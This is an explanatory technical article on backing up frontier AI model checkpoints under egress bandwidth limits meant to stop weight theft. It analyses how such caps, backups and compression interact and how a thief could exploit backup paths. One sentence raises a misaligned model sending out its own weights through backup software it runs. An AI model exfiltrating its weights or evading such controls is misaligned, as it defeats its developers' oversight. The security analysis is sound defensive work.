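# Backing up AI model checkpoints off site when large outbound transfers are restricted

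## Why off-site backup conflicts with limits on outbound data

Off-site backup of AI model checkpoints means keeping a copy of a trained or partly trained model somewhere a disaster at the main site cannot reach. Most organisations protect their important data this way, and for most of them it is routine. Software sends the files over a network to a distant data center every night. Off-site backup is harder for developers of the most capable AI models. Their models can run to terabytes, and anyone who obtains a full copy can run the model, so some developers have begun to cap how much data may leave the systems that hold it. These caps slow backups at least as much as they slow theft.

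### What there is to save

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are enough to run the model on any hardware large enough to hold it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, aims its security controls at the weights in particular because anyone who steals them can use the model without the protections that Anthropic builds around its own service.

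Training a frontier model keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and hardware fails often at that scale. The training software therefore saves the state of the run at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The smallest checkpoints hold only the weights. A full checkpoint, from which training can resume as if it had never stopped, also holds other data, mainly the optimizer state. The optimizer is the procedure that calculates how far to move each weight after each batch of training data. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, bases this calculation on two running averages that it keeps for each weight, one of the recent adjustments computed from the data and one of their squares. A run that restarts from the weights alone has to rebuild these averages, and its progress may suffer for a while. A full checkpoint also records the position in the training data and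 the state of the random number generators, which take up almost no room.

A full checkpoint is several times as large as the weights inside it because it also contains the optimizer state. A developer in the middle of a training run wants to recover the whole checkpoint after a disaster, but a thief who only wants to use the model doesn't need the optimizer state.

### What a backup has to survive

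The usual rule of thumb for backups is to keep three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage medium, with one copy off site. The third copy protects the data if a second copy fails before staff have replaced the first. The second medium protects against a defect that affects a whole product line, such as a batch of bad drives. The off-site copy protects against events that destroy the building.

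Two measures of a backup's quality are its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which the developer can restore work; everything after it is lost. If the last usable checkpoint dates from Monday noon and a fire destroys the site at noon on Wednesday, the developer loses two days of training. The recovery time is how long it takes after the disaster until the model can run or train again. A backup can be good on one measure and poor on the other. For example, a tape in a distant vault may hold yesterday's checkpoint but take a week to fetch, read and load.

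Extra copies give little protection if one event can destroy them all. Engineers call equipment that a single event can destroy together a failure domain. Two drives in one server share a failure domain because a power supply failure can destroy both, and two halls on one campus share one because a flood can reach both. Accounts and passwords also create failure domains. If one administrator can delete files in data centers a thousand miles apart, a thief with that administrator's password can erase the copies in both. Frontier AI sites put an unusual amount of value in one failure domain. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" at these sites, including the investment in infrastructure as well as the weights, algorithms and training data.

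The events a backup must survive differ mostly in how large an area they affect. Hardware failure is the most common and affects the smallest area, so a spare copy in the next rack is enough to recover from it. A power or network outage may stop all work until it ends, even if it destroys nothing, unless a copy elsewhere can run. Fire can destroy a data hall or a building. An armed attack can destroy a campus, and an enemy that attacks one site may well attack another.

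Storing a backup far away does little to protect it from events that come through the network. If an employee deletes the wrong directory, a system that mirrors every change to a second site will delete it there too, so the developer needs an older version that the mirroring does not touch. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key back. They look for the backups first, because a victim with good backups has no reason to pay. The remedy is an immutable copy, which nobody, including administrators, can alter or delete before a set date. If an intruder changes the weights slightly and nobody notices, every later checkpoint will contain the change, and the developer will need a copy from before the intrusion.

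### How the egress limit came about

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out the case for applying one to AI models in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are far larger than most secrets that defenders worry about, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, which a thief who gets in can send out in moments. If the servers that run a model could send out only a little more data than customers need, even an intruder who controlled every one of those servers might be unable to get the weights out.

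Whether this works depends on the ratio of the total text a model sends out over its working life to the size of the model. Greenblatt estimates this ratio from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. Under these laws, the best split is about twenty tokens (word fragments) per weight. He expects a developer's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in service as it was trained on, because with heavier use the developer would have done better to spend more on training a stronger model.

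Several measures shrink the outflow further. Prompts come from outside, so they don't need to be sent back out. Discarded drafts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside. The largest saving would come from compression. The developer trains a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, to imitate the strong one and runs it on both sides of the boundary. The inner side then has to send only what the weaker model failed to predict. Greenblatt thinks this could plausibly reduce each token to 0.1 bits, though he calls himself radically uncertain. At that rate, a model that generates as many tokens in service as it saw in training would send out two bits per weight, compared with the sixteen bits that a weight commonly occupies.

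He estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply stop every thief who does not break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence, though he noted that he was not a security expert. He concedes that the ratio looks worst for cheaper models that serve enormous numbers of requests. But the second estimate depends only on the weaker claim that a thief must take over a conspicuous share of the outbound traffic, which is true for any model of this size.

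Anthropic put a version of these limits into practice in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a set of protections meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Among more than 100 security controls, Anthropic singled out "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as the one most specific to protecting model weights. Its systems monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would very probably trigger an alarm before getting all the weights out. It also reported that setting the limits helped staff learn what data was leaving its internal systems and why, because they had to find this out first.

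The strictest limit on outbound data so far is meant to stop stronger attackers. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale of five security levels that grades the protection of model weights by the most capable attacker it could plausibly stop. The scale runs from amateurs at level 1, through cybercrime groups at level 3, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, according to two people cited by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

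The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading labs, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. They describe a network with no outside connections that contains one or more weight enclaves, isolated areas where systems with direct access to the weights run, whether to train the model, serve it or study its internals. Hardware on the enclave's boundary caps the outbound rate, and the cap is meant to hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defence undetected. This approach requires the model to be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary; otherwise, the developer needs another control. The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right thresholds as an open question. Each developer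 is to set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it is guarding against.

Anthropic's later public statements are more about isolating networks than limiting transfer rates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals that leaves out details that might help attackers, does not mention egress limits. It does include the goal of testing, at very small scale, how the company would work on isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models for users, into isolated environments in the near future. It had mostly postponed the matching physical security. If other developers also isolate their systems, moving backups off site will become harder.

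### The conflict, stated exactly

Suppose a developer wants to back up a checkpoint of size S off site, the weights inside it have size W, and the limit allows an outbound rate of R. The backup takes time S/R. A thief who controls the same path can copy out the weights in time W/R. Since W is never larger than S, any limit that lets the backup finish in a given time also lets the thief finish within that time.

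Under the same limit on outbound data, a thief can usually copy a model out sooner than its developer can back up a full checkpoint, because the thief has less to transfer. The thief can leave out the optimizer state and may also round the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality somewhat. The developer wants to recover the exact numbers, so the backup can't be rounded in the same way.

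The same arithmetic limits how recent the recovery point can be. Suppose the developer sets the cap so that stealing the weights would take at least a time D, long enough for somebody to notice. Then W/R is at least D, and T is at least D multiplied by S/W. Off-site copies sent over that path can arrive at most once every T, and each is already T old on arrival, so the newest off-site copy is nearly 2T old just before the next one arrives. If the cap makes theft take 100 days, a disaster could erase almost 200 days of training, which is longer than many training runs last, even if the developer sends only the weights. Sending a full checkpoint increases the loss in proportion to its size.

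A finished model is easier to back up because its weights no longer change, so a single slow copy stays valid for as long as the developer uses the model. But for the 100 days it takes to transfer, the copy would use all the permitted outbound bandwidth, leaving none for the model's answers.

Exempting the backup from the cap would weaken protection against a skilled thief. Staff know when the backup runs and where it goes, so they could allow fast transfers to one approved address and keep the cap on everything else. This would still help against an unskilled thief. But the cap's main advantage is that a device can enforce it by counting bytes, without checking whether a transfer is legitimate. With an exemption, security again depends on software that recognises approved transfers, and an intruder who can imitate or redirect one gets the full rate. The approved address also becomes a second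 place where an intruder could steal the weights.

How serious the conflict is depends on what the limit measures. Under Greenblatt's scheme, the developer has an outbound data budget for the model's whole life, and a single backup might use up all of it. His strictest design for the building lets nothing leave except people, whom guards search on the way out, so a backup tape could not leave either. (He does allow staff to carry the weights by hand from a training site to a separate site that serves the model.) With alarms like Anthropic's, a nightly transfer of several terabytes looks just like the theft they are meant to detect. Staff could configure the system to expect the transfer, but this would give a thief a large and regular flow to hide in. If the cap is built into hardware, making an exception requires changing the hardware.

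Greenblatt also suggests a defense against slow theft that works poorly for backups. A developer can periodically reorder a running model's neurons without changing what the model does, so pieces a thief copied in March don't fit pieces copied in April. A stored checkpoint keeps the same order, so a thief who reads from the backup can spread the copying over as many months as the limit requires.

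Besides spies and criminals, Redwood Research and Thiergart et al. both consider the threat of a misaligned model that tries to send out its own weights. Such a model might be writing or running the backup software.

### Where the SL5 Standard leaves backup

Thiergart and colleagues name confidentiality, integrity and availability as security objectives for the weights and the other assets they want to protect. Availability means that the rightful owner can use the asset when needed, and backup is the usual way to ensure it. They also expect hostile states to want either to acquire advanced AI or to keep a rival from having it, and destroying the weights would be enough to achieve the second aim.

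Yet version 0.1 omits backup. The draft takes its structure from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST that sorts security controls into twenty families. The draft includes ten of these families but leaves out contingency planning, which covers backups, alternate storage sites and recovery, and media protection, which covers storing, moving and erasing tapes and drives.

The first version of the SL5 draft covers only what a developer must begin years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, but it states that level 5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The complete version is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. A developer who adopts such baselines also takes on their contingency controls, which can conflict with the draft's limits on outbound data. For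 systems where a failure would do the most harm, NIST calls for backups to be sent to an alternate storage site at a rate that fits the recovery point and recovery time objectives, while the SL5 draft requires an outbound rate so low that weights cannot leave. The draft comes closest to reconciling the two by requiring larger transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted physical media.

Some of the draft's provisions make a backup more necessary. Each weight enclave has to sit in a single facility, so one fire or missile can destroy everything in it. Chips may erase their contents when they detect tampering. It is still undecided how far sites should share power, cooling and fire suppression, which affects whether one failure could disable several sites.

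The omission may not last. An unofficially hosted copy of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still numbered 0.1 and has 43 controls in ten families. Thiergart presented the overlay at a NIST (2026) workshop, where RAND gave a talk on a standard for level 3 and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave one on a framework for AI data centers. At least one other framework, *AAIRAF* (2026) from the US contractor MTSI, already has headings for model and data backup and for contingency planning.

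### Four ways out

A developer who wants both a cap on outbound data and a backup can choose from four arrangements, alone or in combination. The simplest is to keep every copy inside the secured site, spread across as many failure domains as the site offers. This requires no outbound transfer, but no copy would survive if the whole site were lost.

Another option is to encrypt the checkpoint, store it off site and keep the keys somewhere else, so that a thief who takes the copy cannot read it. But encrypted data still counts toward a cap on outbound transfers, so the developer needs either a connection with a higher limit or a vehicle to carry the copy on physical storage.

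A second site, built and guarded to the same standard, can hold a ready-to-run copy, but it also gives attackers a second place to target. Alternatively, staff can write the checkpoint to tape or drives and carry it to a vault. This bypasses the network cap, so protection against theft in transit and storage depends on guards, locks and custody records instead.

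## How much must be saved, and how long it takes to leave

Whether a backup can pass through an egress limit in a useful time depends mainly on the checkpoint's size. This is easy to estimate because almost everything in a checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of weights, which developers usually quote as the model's parameter count.

### The size of a checkpoint

Large models usually train with both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. The software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, at 4 bytes, because a single training step often changes a weight by so little that a 16-bit number would round the change away. The Adam optimizer adds two running averages per weight, at 4 bytes each. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering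 training runs after failures, gives the same figure. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 2 TB for the 16-bit weights alone and 14 TB for everything required to resume training.

Published models match the smaller figure. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 TB, or almost exactly 2 bytes per parameter. Z.ai released only the weights, but at 14 bytes per parameter a full checkpoint would be about 10.5 TB. The larger figure is close to that in a storage benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which imitates the checkpoints of Meta's Llama 3 models. These take up 105 GB for 8 billion parameters and 5.29 TB for 405 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter. MLCommons extrapolates to 15 TB for a trillion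 parameters, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. That must include the master copy, since Adam's averages alone would take 8 TB.

The amount of data to save and the time needed to transfer it both depend on choices the developer makes. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 958.52 GB, or about one byte per parameter (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, 2025). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026) because its weights are in a 4-bit format (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card).

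The optimizer state can shrink too. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, according to *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model trained mostly with Muon. This reduces a full checkpoint to about 10 bytes per parameter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing each of Adam's averages in 2 bytes or even 1, for a total of 10 or 8 bytes per parameter. The leanest version of Adam compared in *M+Adam* (2026) has no 32-bit master copy and needs only 6.

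A low-precision format for the finished model doesn't make the full checkpoint equally small. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with quantization-aware training. This method prepares a model to run on coarsely rounded weights, but it normally keeps more precise weights until training ends. At 10 to 14 bytes per parameter, a resumable checkpoint of a model that size would be 28 to 39 TB, which is 18 to 25 times as large as the file a thief would need to run the model.

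### How long the transfer takes

The table below divides these sizes by two egress limits. Both are examples, because developers generally keep their limits secret. A limit of 100 GB a day allows an average of about 9 megabits per second, which is slow for a home internet connection. A limit of 1 GB a day allows less than twice the speed of a dial-up modem.

| Contents, for a model of one trillion parameters | Size | At 100 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
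|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | about 0.5 TB | 5 days | 500 days |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 20 days | 2,000 days |
| Resumable checkpoint, Muon | 10 TB | 100 days | 10,000 days |
| Resumable checkpoint, Adam | 14 TB | 140 days | 14,000 days |

At the lower limit, the 16-bit weights take five and a half years to transfer and the full Adam checkpoint takes 38 years. All these times assume the backup gets the whole allowance. If customers' traffic uses nine-tenths of it, every transfer takes ten times as long, and even with a limit of 100 GB a day the 16-bit weights take 200 days.

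A training run also produces many checkpoints. MLCommons estimates the number from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A common rule of thumb is to save about twenty checkpoints for each expected failure, so that each failure loses only about 5% of the work done since the previous failure. That comes to 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. At 14 TB each, they add up to about 2.2 petabytes (2,200 TB) a day. Sending one checkpoint off site at 100 GB a day takes 140 days, during which the run would save about 21,700 more.

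Most of these checkpoints exist only so that training can restart after a chip breaks, and the software can soon overwrite them. But developers also keep some older ones, for instance to restore a version from before an intrusion. Even for a small model, the total can be large. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) lists 558 published checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each is only 26 GiB, but together they take up more than 15 TB, about as much as one full checkpoint of a model 140 times larger. For a trillion-parameter model, sending ten full Adam checkpoints off site at 100 GB a day would take 1,400 days.

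### Sending less

The simplest way to send less data is to back up only a few milestone checkpoints. Tübingen ML Cloud's *Backup and Preservation*, a guide for users of a university computing service, advises researchers to give priority to checkpoints that are expensive to reproduce. For a frontier model, these would include the checkpoint at the end of pretraining (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text), the one at the end of each later stage, and the version that customers use. The recovery point is then the last milestone whose transfer finished. The limit may allow only a few milestones anyway. At 100 GB a day, five sets of 16-bit weights can be sent during a 100-day run, but not one full Adam checkpoint.

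Leaving out the optimizer state makes the backup seven times smaller. For a finished model, this loses nothing the developer needs unless they want to continue the same training run. For an unfinished one, *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer state as essential to a successful restart, while *LLMTailor* (2026) mentions the milder risk of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. The milder view seems more accurate. People who download an open model and train it further almost always start without its optimizer state, and they get good results by keeping the first adjustments very small while Adam rebuilds its averages. The resumed run would no longer match the original, though. A compromise is to send the 32-bit master copy of the weights without the averages. At 100 GB a day, this takes 40 days instead of 20, but it preserves the small changes that 16-bit weights round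 away.

Lossless compression shrinks the file without changing any of the numbers in it. In BF16, the most common 16-bit format for AI models, each weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and seven for the remaining digits. Most weights in a trained model are of similar size, so a few exponents occur very often. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) covers, the seven most common exponents account for more than 95% of the weights. A code that gives the shortest symbols to the most common exponents needs fewer than three bits per exponent on average, instead of eight. The other eight bits of each weight hardly compress. The theoretical limit is therefore about 10.6 bits per weight, which would cut the 20-day transfer to a little over 13 days.

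In tests, compression comes close to this limit for 16-bit weights but saves less on formats that have already discarded most of the spare digits. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) reduced the size of a small BF16 model by 33% and an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters by 17%. Another method for 8-bit weights saved up to 26.9%, according to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026). Heilper and Singer saved only 5% on a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, because the weights themselves looked random and only the scaling factors (numbers that each apply to a small group of weights) got any smaller.

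*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports far more room for compression in 4-bit weights, with only 0.6 to 1.0 bits of information in each. The two results are for different 4-bit formats, which may explain the gap. The format in the DeepSeek-R1 test rescales each group of sixteen weights to fill the available range, which leaves little redundancy to remove. A developer would have to measure its own files before relying on either figure.

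Lossless compression adds very little time to recovery. Waddington and Constantinescu of IBM built a compressor that can unpack 3.76 GiB per second on 16 processor cores. At that speed, 2 TB of weights would take about eight minutes to unpack.

A developer who already has one checkpoint off site can send only what has changed since. The software compares the new checkpoint with the old one bit by bit and writes a zero wherever they agree, because long runs of zeros compress well. Waddington and Constantinescu tried this on 28 TiB of checkpoints from six public models, and the compressed differences averaged about 60% of the original size. This isn't much better than the 67% that Heilper and Singer got by compressing a single BF16 model on its own.

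The size of an update varies widely around the average, falling over the course of training as the weights change less and less. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the differences in a sample of the weights fell from about 40% of full size early in training to less than 10% near the end. At 10%, an update to 2 TB of weights would take two days to send at 100 GB a day. Heilper and Singer found the same trend in a smaller model, though their best result was still 38% of full size. These figures come from neighbouring checkpoints in a published series. If a tight limit forces the developer to space its off-site copies further apart, more bits will change between copies and the saving will probably be smaller.

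None of these results covers the optimizer state, which makes up most of a full checkpoint. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that makes the weights 16 times smaller by storing differences and halves the optimizer state by rounding each value to one of a limited set. If the master copy and averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter, were all halved, a 14 TB checkpoint would shrink to about 6 TB and take 61 days to send at 100 GB a day. But the rounding loses information, so training would resume from a slightly different state.

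Differences also make recovery more fragile. To recover, the developer needs the first full copy, which still has to leave at full size, and every difference since then. If one difference is damaged, all the later ones are useless. Han and colleagues note that recovery also takes longer as the chain grows, because the software has to apply the differences in order. Their own system keeps the differences in memory close to the chips and sends full checkpoints to remote storage, whereas a developer under an egress limit would rather send the differences.

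Anything that makes a backup smaller can make the thief's task smaller too.

### Saving the recipe instead of the model

The backup is smallest if it contains no weights, only what the developer would need to train the model again. The code, settings and random seeds take up very little space. The seeds fix the starting weights and the order of the training data. Tübingen ML Cloud also recommends recording the exact software versions and keeping a copy of the software environment.

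The training data can be as large as a checkpoint. RAND (2024) mentions a rumour that GPT-4's exceeded 10 TB. Most of this data comes from outside, so the developer can keep a copy there before bringing it into the secured site. But some is created inside, such as text that another model wrote for training or records of the model's own attempts at practice tasks. The developer would have to send this data out under the limit or generate it again.

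Retraining with the same recipe will rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A training run adds up results from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first, how many chips there are and which software version they run. Tiny differences then grow over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but they would still need equivalent hardware and a complete record of the original run, including restarts after failures, batches of data that engineers skipped and settings they changed by hand. They also could not reproduce arithmetic errors that chips made without anyone detecting them.

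The developer would therefore end up with only a similar model, and would have to repeat the tests it ran on the original, including safety tests. It would also have to pay for training twice. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The delay may matter more than the money. BLOOM took three and a half months to train on 384 chips, and a disaster that destroys the weights may also destroy the chips.

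Even so, retraining can be the only realistic option if everything has to go over the network. A developer could train a model like BLOOM well over a dozen times in the time it takes to send one copy of a trillion 16-bit weights off site at 1 GB a day.

### Whether limits work, and how low they can go

Experts disagree about whether egress limits are worth having. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials, and describes a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that have access to the weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly interfere with legitimate use, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND found a similar split over other strict measures that would reduce developers' productivity.

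Part of this dispute is about the ratio of a model's output to its size. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) followed up Greenblatt's proposal to compress a model's answers before sending them out. They guess that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model also takes up about 1 TB. A limit just high enough to serve customers would then delay a thief by only one day. One reader of their post put both figures at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text for each data center separately, and Rinberg largely agreed. These figures leave the ratio highly uncertain, but they don't suggest that a limit without compression would delay a thief for long.

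A thief who took the whole allowance would make every request to OpenAI fail for 24 hours, and another reader objected that someone would surely notice. One day is the worst case, which assumes that nobody reacts. A thief who wanted to stay hidden would need much longer.

The researchers then measured how much they could compress the answers. Their first method works like Greenblatt's, with a small open model making the predictions. On real conversations between people and chatbots, it reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Small add-ons to the model, each trained on a single topic, reduced it to about 10%, even when the software had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone. The researchers estimate that a developer could lower the limit until a theft took five days with the first method, or ten days with the add-ons. They also asked the model to rewrite its own answers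 as briefly as possible, which doesn't preserve the original wording. This reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3% of their original size, which by the same estimate would allow a limit that made a theft take 20 days.

In their most extreme method, a weaker model outside the boundary drafts an answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to the stronger model inside, so only ten bits have to come out. The weaker model then revises its draft. Depending on the test, this corrected 7% to 72% of the answers that the weaker model had got wrong on its own. If the method worked every time, the developer could make a theft take 250 days. The researchers say it isn't ready for production because it often fails.

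Such progress makes network backups slower, because the developer can lower the limit as the answers shrink, but the checkpoint stays the same size. If 1 TB of text a day shrinks to a tenth of its size, the limit can fall to 100 GB a day, the higher of the two limits in the table. If the question-and-answer method became reliable, the limit could fall to about 4 GB a day. A trillion 16-bit weights would then take 500 days to leave, and a full Adam checkpoint nearly ten years.

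## Redundant copies inside the secured site

An egress limit slows data leaving the protected system but not transfers within it. A link of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, can carry a 14 TB checkpoint to another building on the site in about 19 minutes, while sending it off site at 100 GB a day would take 140 days. A developer can keep as many copies inside the perimeter as it has storage for and refresh them many times a day. How well these copies protect against loss depends on how many of them a single event can damage.

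### Copies in the memory of other machines

The quickest copies are kept in main memory instead of on disk. Each machine in a training run can keep a recent copy of its own share of the checkpoint in memory and send another to a partner machine. A run on 16,000 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3, needs 2,000 machines if each holds eight chips. A 14 TB checkpoint is then 7 GB per machine, which a 400-gigabit link can send in about a seventh of a second. When a machine breaks, its replacement fetches the missing share from the partner, and the run repeats only the last few steps.

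Copying this often could slow training. According to Han and colleagues, Gemini, an earlier checkpointing system unrelated to Google's models, splits the data into 32 MiB chunks so that the copying fits into idle moments in the run. They compared their own system with its rivals by adding the time to load the saved checkpoint to the time to repeat the lost steps. On models of 20 billion parameters, repeating the steps alone took longer with the rival systems than the whole software recovery took with Han's. After a larger failure, there may be no replacement machines. *Leto* (2026) describes a way to resume training on the surviving hardware.

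These copies mainly protect against the failure of single machines. If two of the 2,000 machines fail at the same moment, the chance that they are partners is only 1 in 1,999, and if they are, the run can fall back on an older checkpoint in storage. But a power cut erases the main memory of every machine at once, including these copies.

### Replication and erasure coding

Drives keep their contents without power. The simplest way to protect a checkpoint on drives is replication, which means storing several full copies. Three copies of a 14 TB checkpoint take up 42 TB, and the developer still has one after losing any two.

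Erasure coding gives more protection for less storage. For example, to protect the numbers 3 and 5, a storage system can treat them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2. The line reaches 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 4, and the system saves those heights too. Any two points fix a straight line, so any two of the four saved numbers are enough to recover the 3 and the 5. Real systems use curves instead of lines. Ten pieces of data fix a curve, and the system calculates four more points on it. The calculation uses arithmetic that never rounds, so the rebuilt data match the original bit for bit.

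If a 14 TB checkpoint is split into ten data pieces and four redundant pieces are added, each piece is 1.4 TB. The fourteen pieces take up 19.6 TB, less than half the space of three full copies, and the checkpoint can be recovered if any four pieces are lost.

This is safer than keeping three full copies only if storage failures are rare enough. Suppose each copy or piece has a 1% chance of failing before staff can replace it, and the failures are unrelated. The chance of losing all three copies is then one in a million, while the chance of losing five or more of the fourteen pieces is about 0.19 in a million. If the chance of each failure is 10%, the copies are safer, with a one in a thousand chance of losing all three, compared with about nine in a thousand for losing five or more pieces. Drives in a well-run data center are much closer to the 1% case.

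Repairs require reading more data with erasure coding than with replication. To rebuild one lost 1.4 TB piece, the system has to read ten others, 14 TB in total, whereas replication copies only the lost data. This hardly matters inside a site. Between sites with a tight egress limit, a single repair could take months, so erasure coding across sites is practical only where the connection is fast.

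Erasure coding also works for data in memory. A machine that serves a finished model holds intermediate results for every conversation in progress. If it loses those results, users have to wait. *GhostServe* (2026) describes a system that uses erasure coding to protect this data. The system recovered from faults up to 2.7 times as fast as existing methods and saved checkpoints up to 2.1 times as fast.

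### Rooms, buildings and the Strasbourg fire

Drive failures are mostly unrelated, but a fire can destroy every drive in a room at once. If a developer spreads the fourteen pieces over three rooms, the fullest room holds at least five. A fire there leaves at most nine pieces, and recovering the checkpoint takes ten. If the developer uses four rooms, with 4, 4, 3 and 3 pieces, the checkpoint survives the loss of any one room. After a fire in a room with four pieces, though, one more drive failure destroys the checkpoint unless the system has already rebuilt the missing pieces somewhere else.

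If the pieces are spread evenly over r rooms, losing one room leaves (r − 1)/r of the stored data. The remaining data must be at least as large as the checkpoint, so the developer needs storage of at least r/(r − 1) times the checkpoint's size. For a 14 TB checkpoint, that is 21 TB with three rooms and 18.7 TB with four. The 19.6 TB in the example is enough for four rooms but not for three. A fifth redundant piece would bring the total to 21 TB, which is enough for three rooms.

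The storage software can follow such a plan only if staff have specified which drives share a room. Staff also need to know which rooms could burn together. A fire on 10 March 2021 at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French hosting company, showed how easily a plan on paper can get this wrong. BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed the events in its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

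The fire started at 00:35 on the ground floor of the SBG2 building, almost simultaneously in a battery room and in the separate room that held the batteries' power converter. OVHcloud had designed the building to let outside air through to cool the servers, which also let smoke spread easily. Detectors found smoke on every floor within 15 minutes, and by 02:00 the whole building was on fire. Fourteen pieces spread over four rooms of SBG2, or over all six of its levels, would all have burned.

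Separate buildings did better. SBG1, a stack of shipping containers next door, lost four of its twelve rooms. SBG3, a concrete building behind a wall rated to hold back fire for two hours, suffered less, although firefighters found that people had left fire doors open during the evacuation. If a developer had placed the 4, 4, 3 and 3 pieces in the site's four working buildings, with four in SBG2, those four would have been lost. Losing even one more in a burnt room of SBG1 would have destroyed the checkpoint. To survive the loss of any two of the four buildings, a developer could store sixteen pieces, eight of them redundant, with four in each building. These would take up 28 TB, a third less than three full copies.

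The site's redundant power supply made the fire harder to fight. Firefighters could not use much water while the equipment was live. The order to cut the power came at 00:58, but the site had two grid connections, generators that started automatically and a large stock of charged batteries. BEA-RI estimates that the site was not electrically safe until about 02:30. OVHcloud had not installed automatic extinguishers, the only hydrant delivered too little water, and a fireboat did not arrive until about 03:00.

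Even data that survived the fire could be unavailable afterwards, because OVHcloud shut down power and other utilities across the site so that engineers could check them before restarting the undamaged parts. About 3.6 million websites were offline at the peak. Data Center Dynamics reported that some customers' backups were in the same data center or on the same campus as the original data. According to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*, OVHcloud had said in its registration document that this was possible.

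### Daejeon: data judged too large to copy

At the end of September 2025, a battery fire hit the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that runs South Korean government systems. The fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. The destroyed systems included G-Drive, where officials kept 858 TB of work files. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that the government judged on 2 October that G-Drive would be difficult to recover because nobody had backed it up.

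An interior ministry source said in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* that G-Drive "couldn't have a backup system due to its large capacity". G-Drive's 858 TB is small by the standards of AI training. It equals about 61 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, which a training run would write in under ten hours at the rate MLCommons estimates. The service also has two other sites, in Gwangju and Daegu. By the rule above, spreading G-Drive over all three with erasure coding would have needed 50% more storage, or another 429 TB. AI developers could easily make the same decision, since an egress limit makes every full checkpoint look too large to back up.

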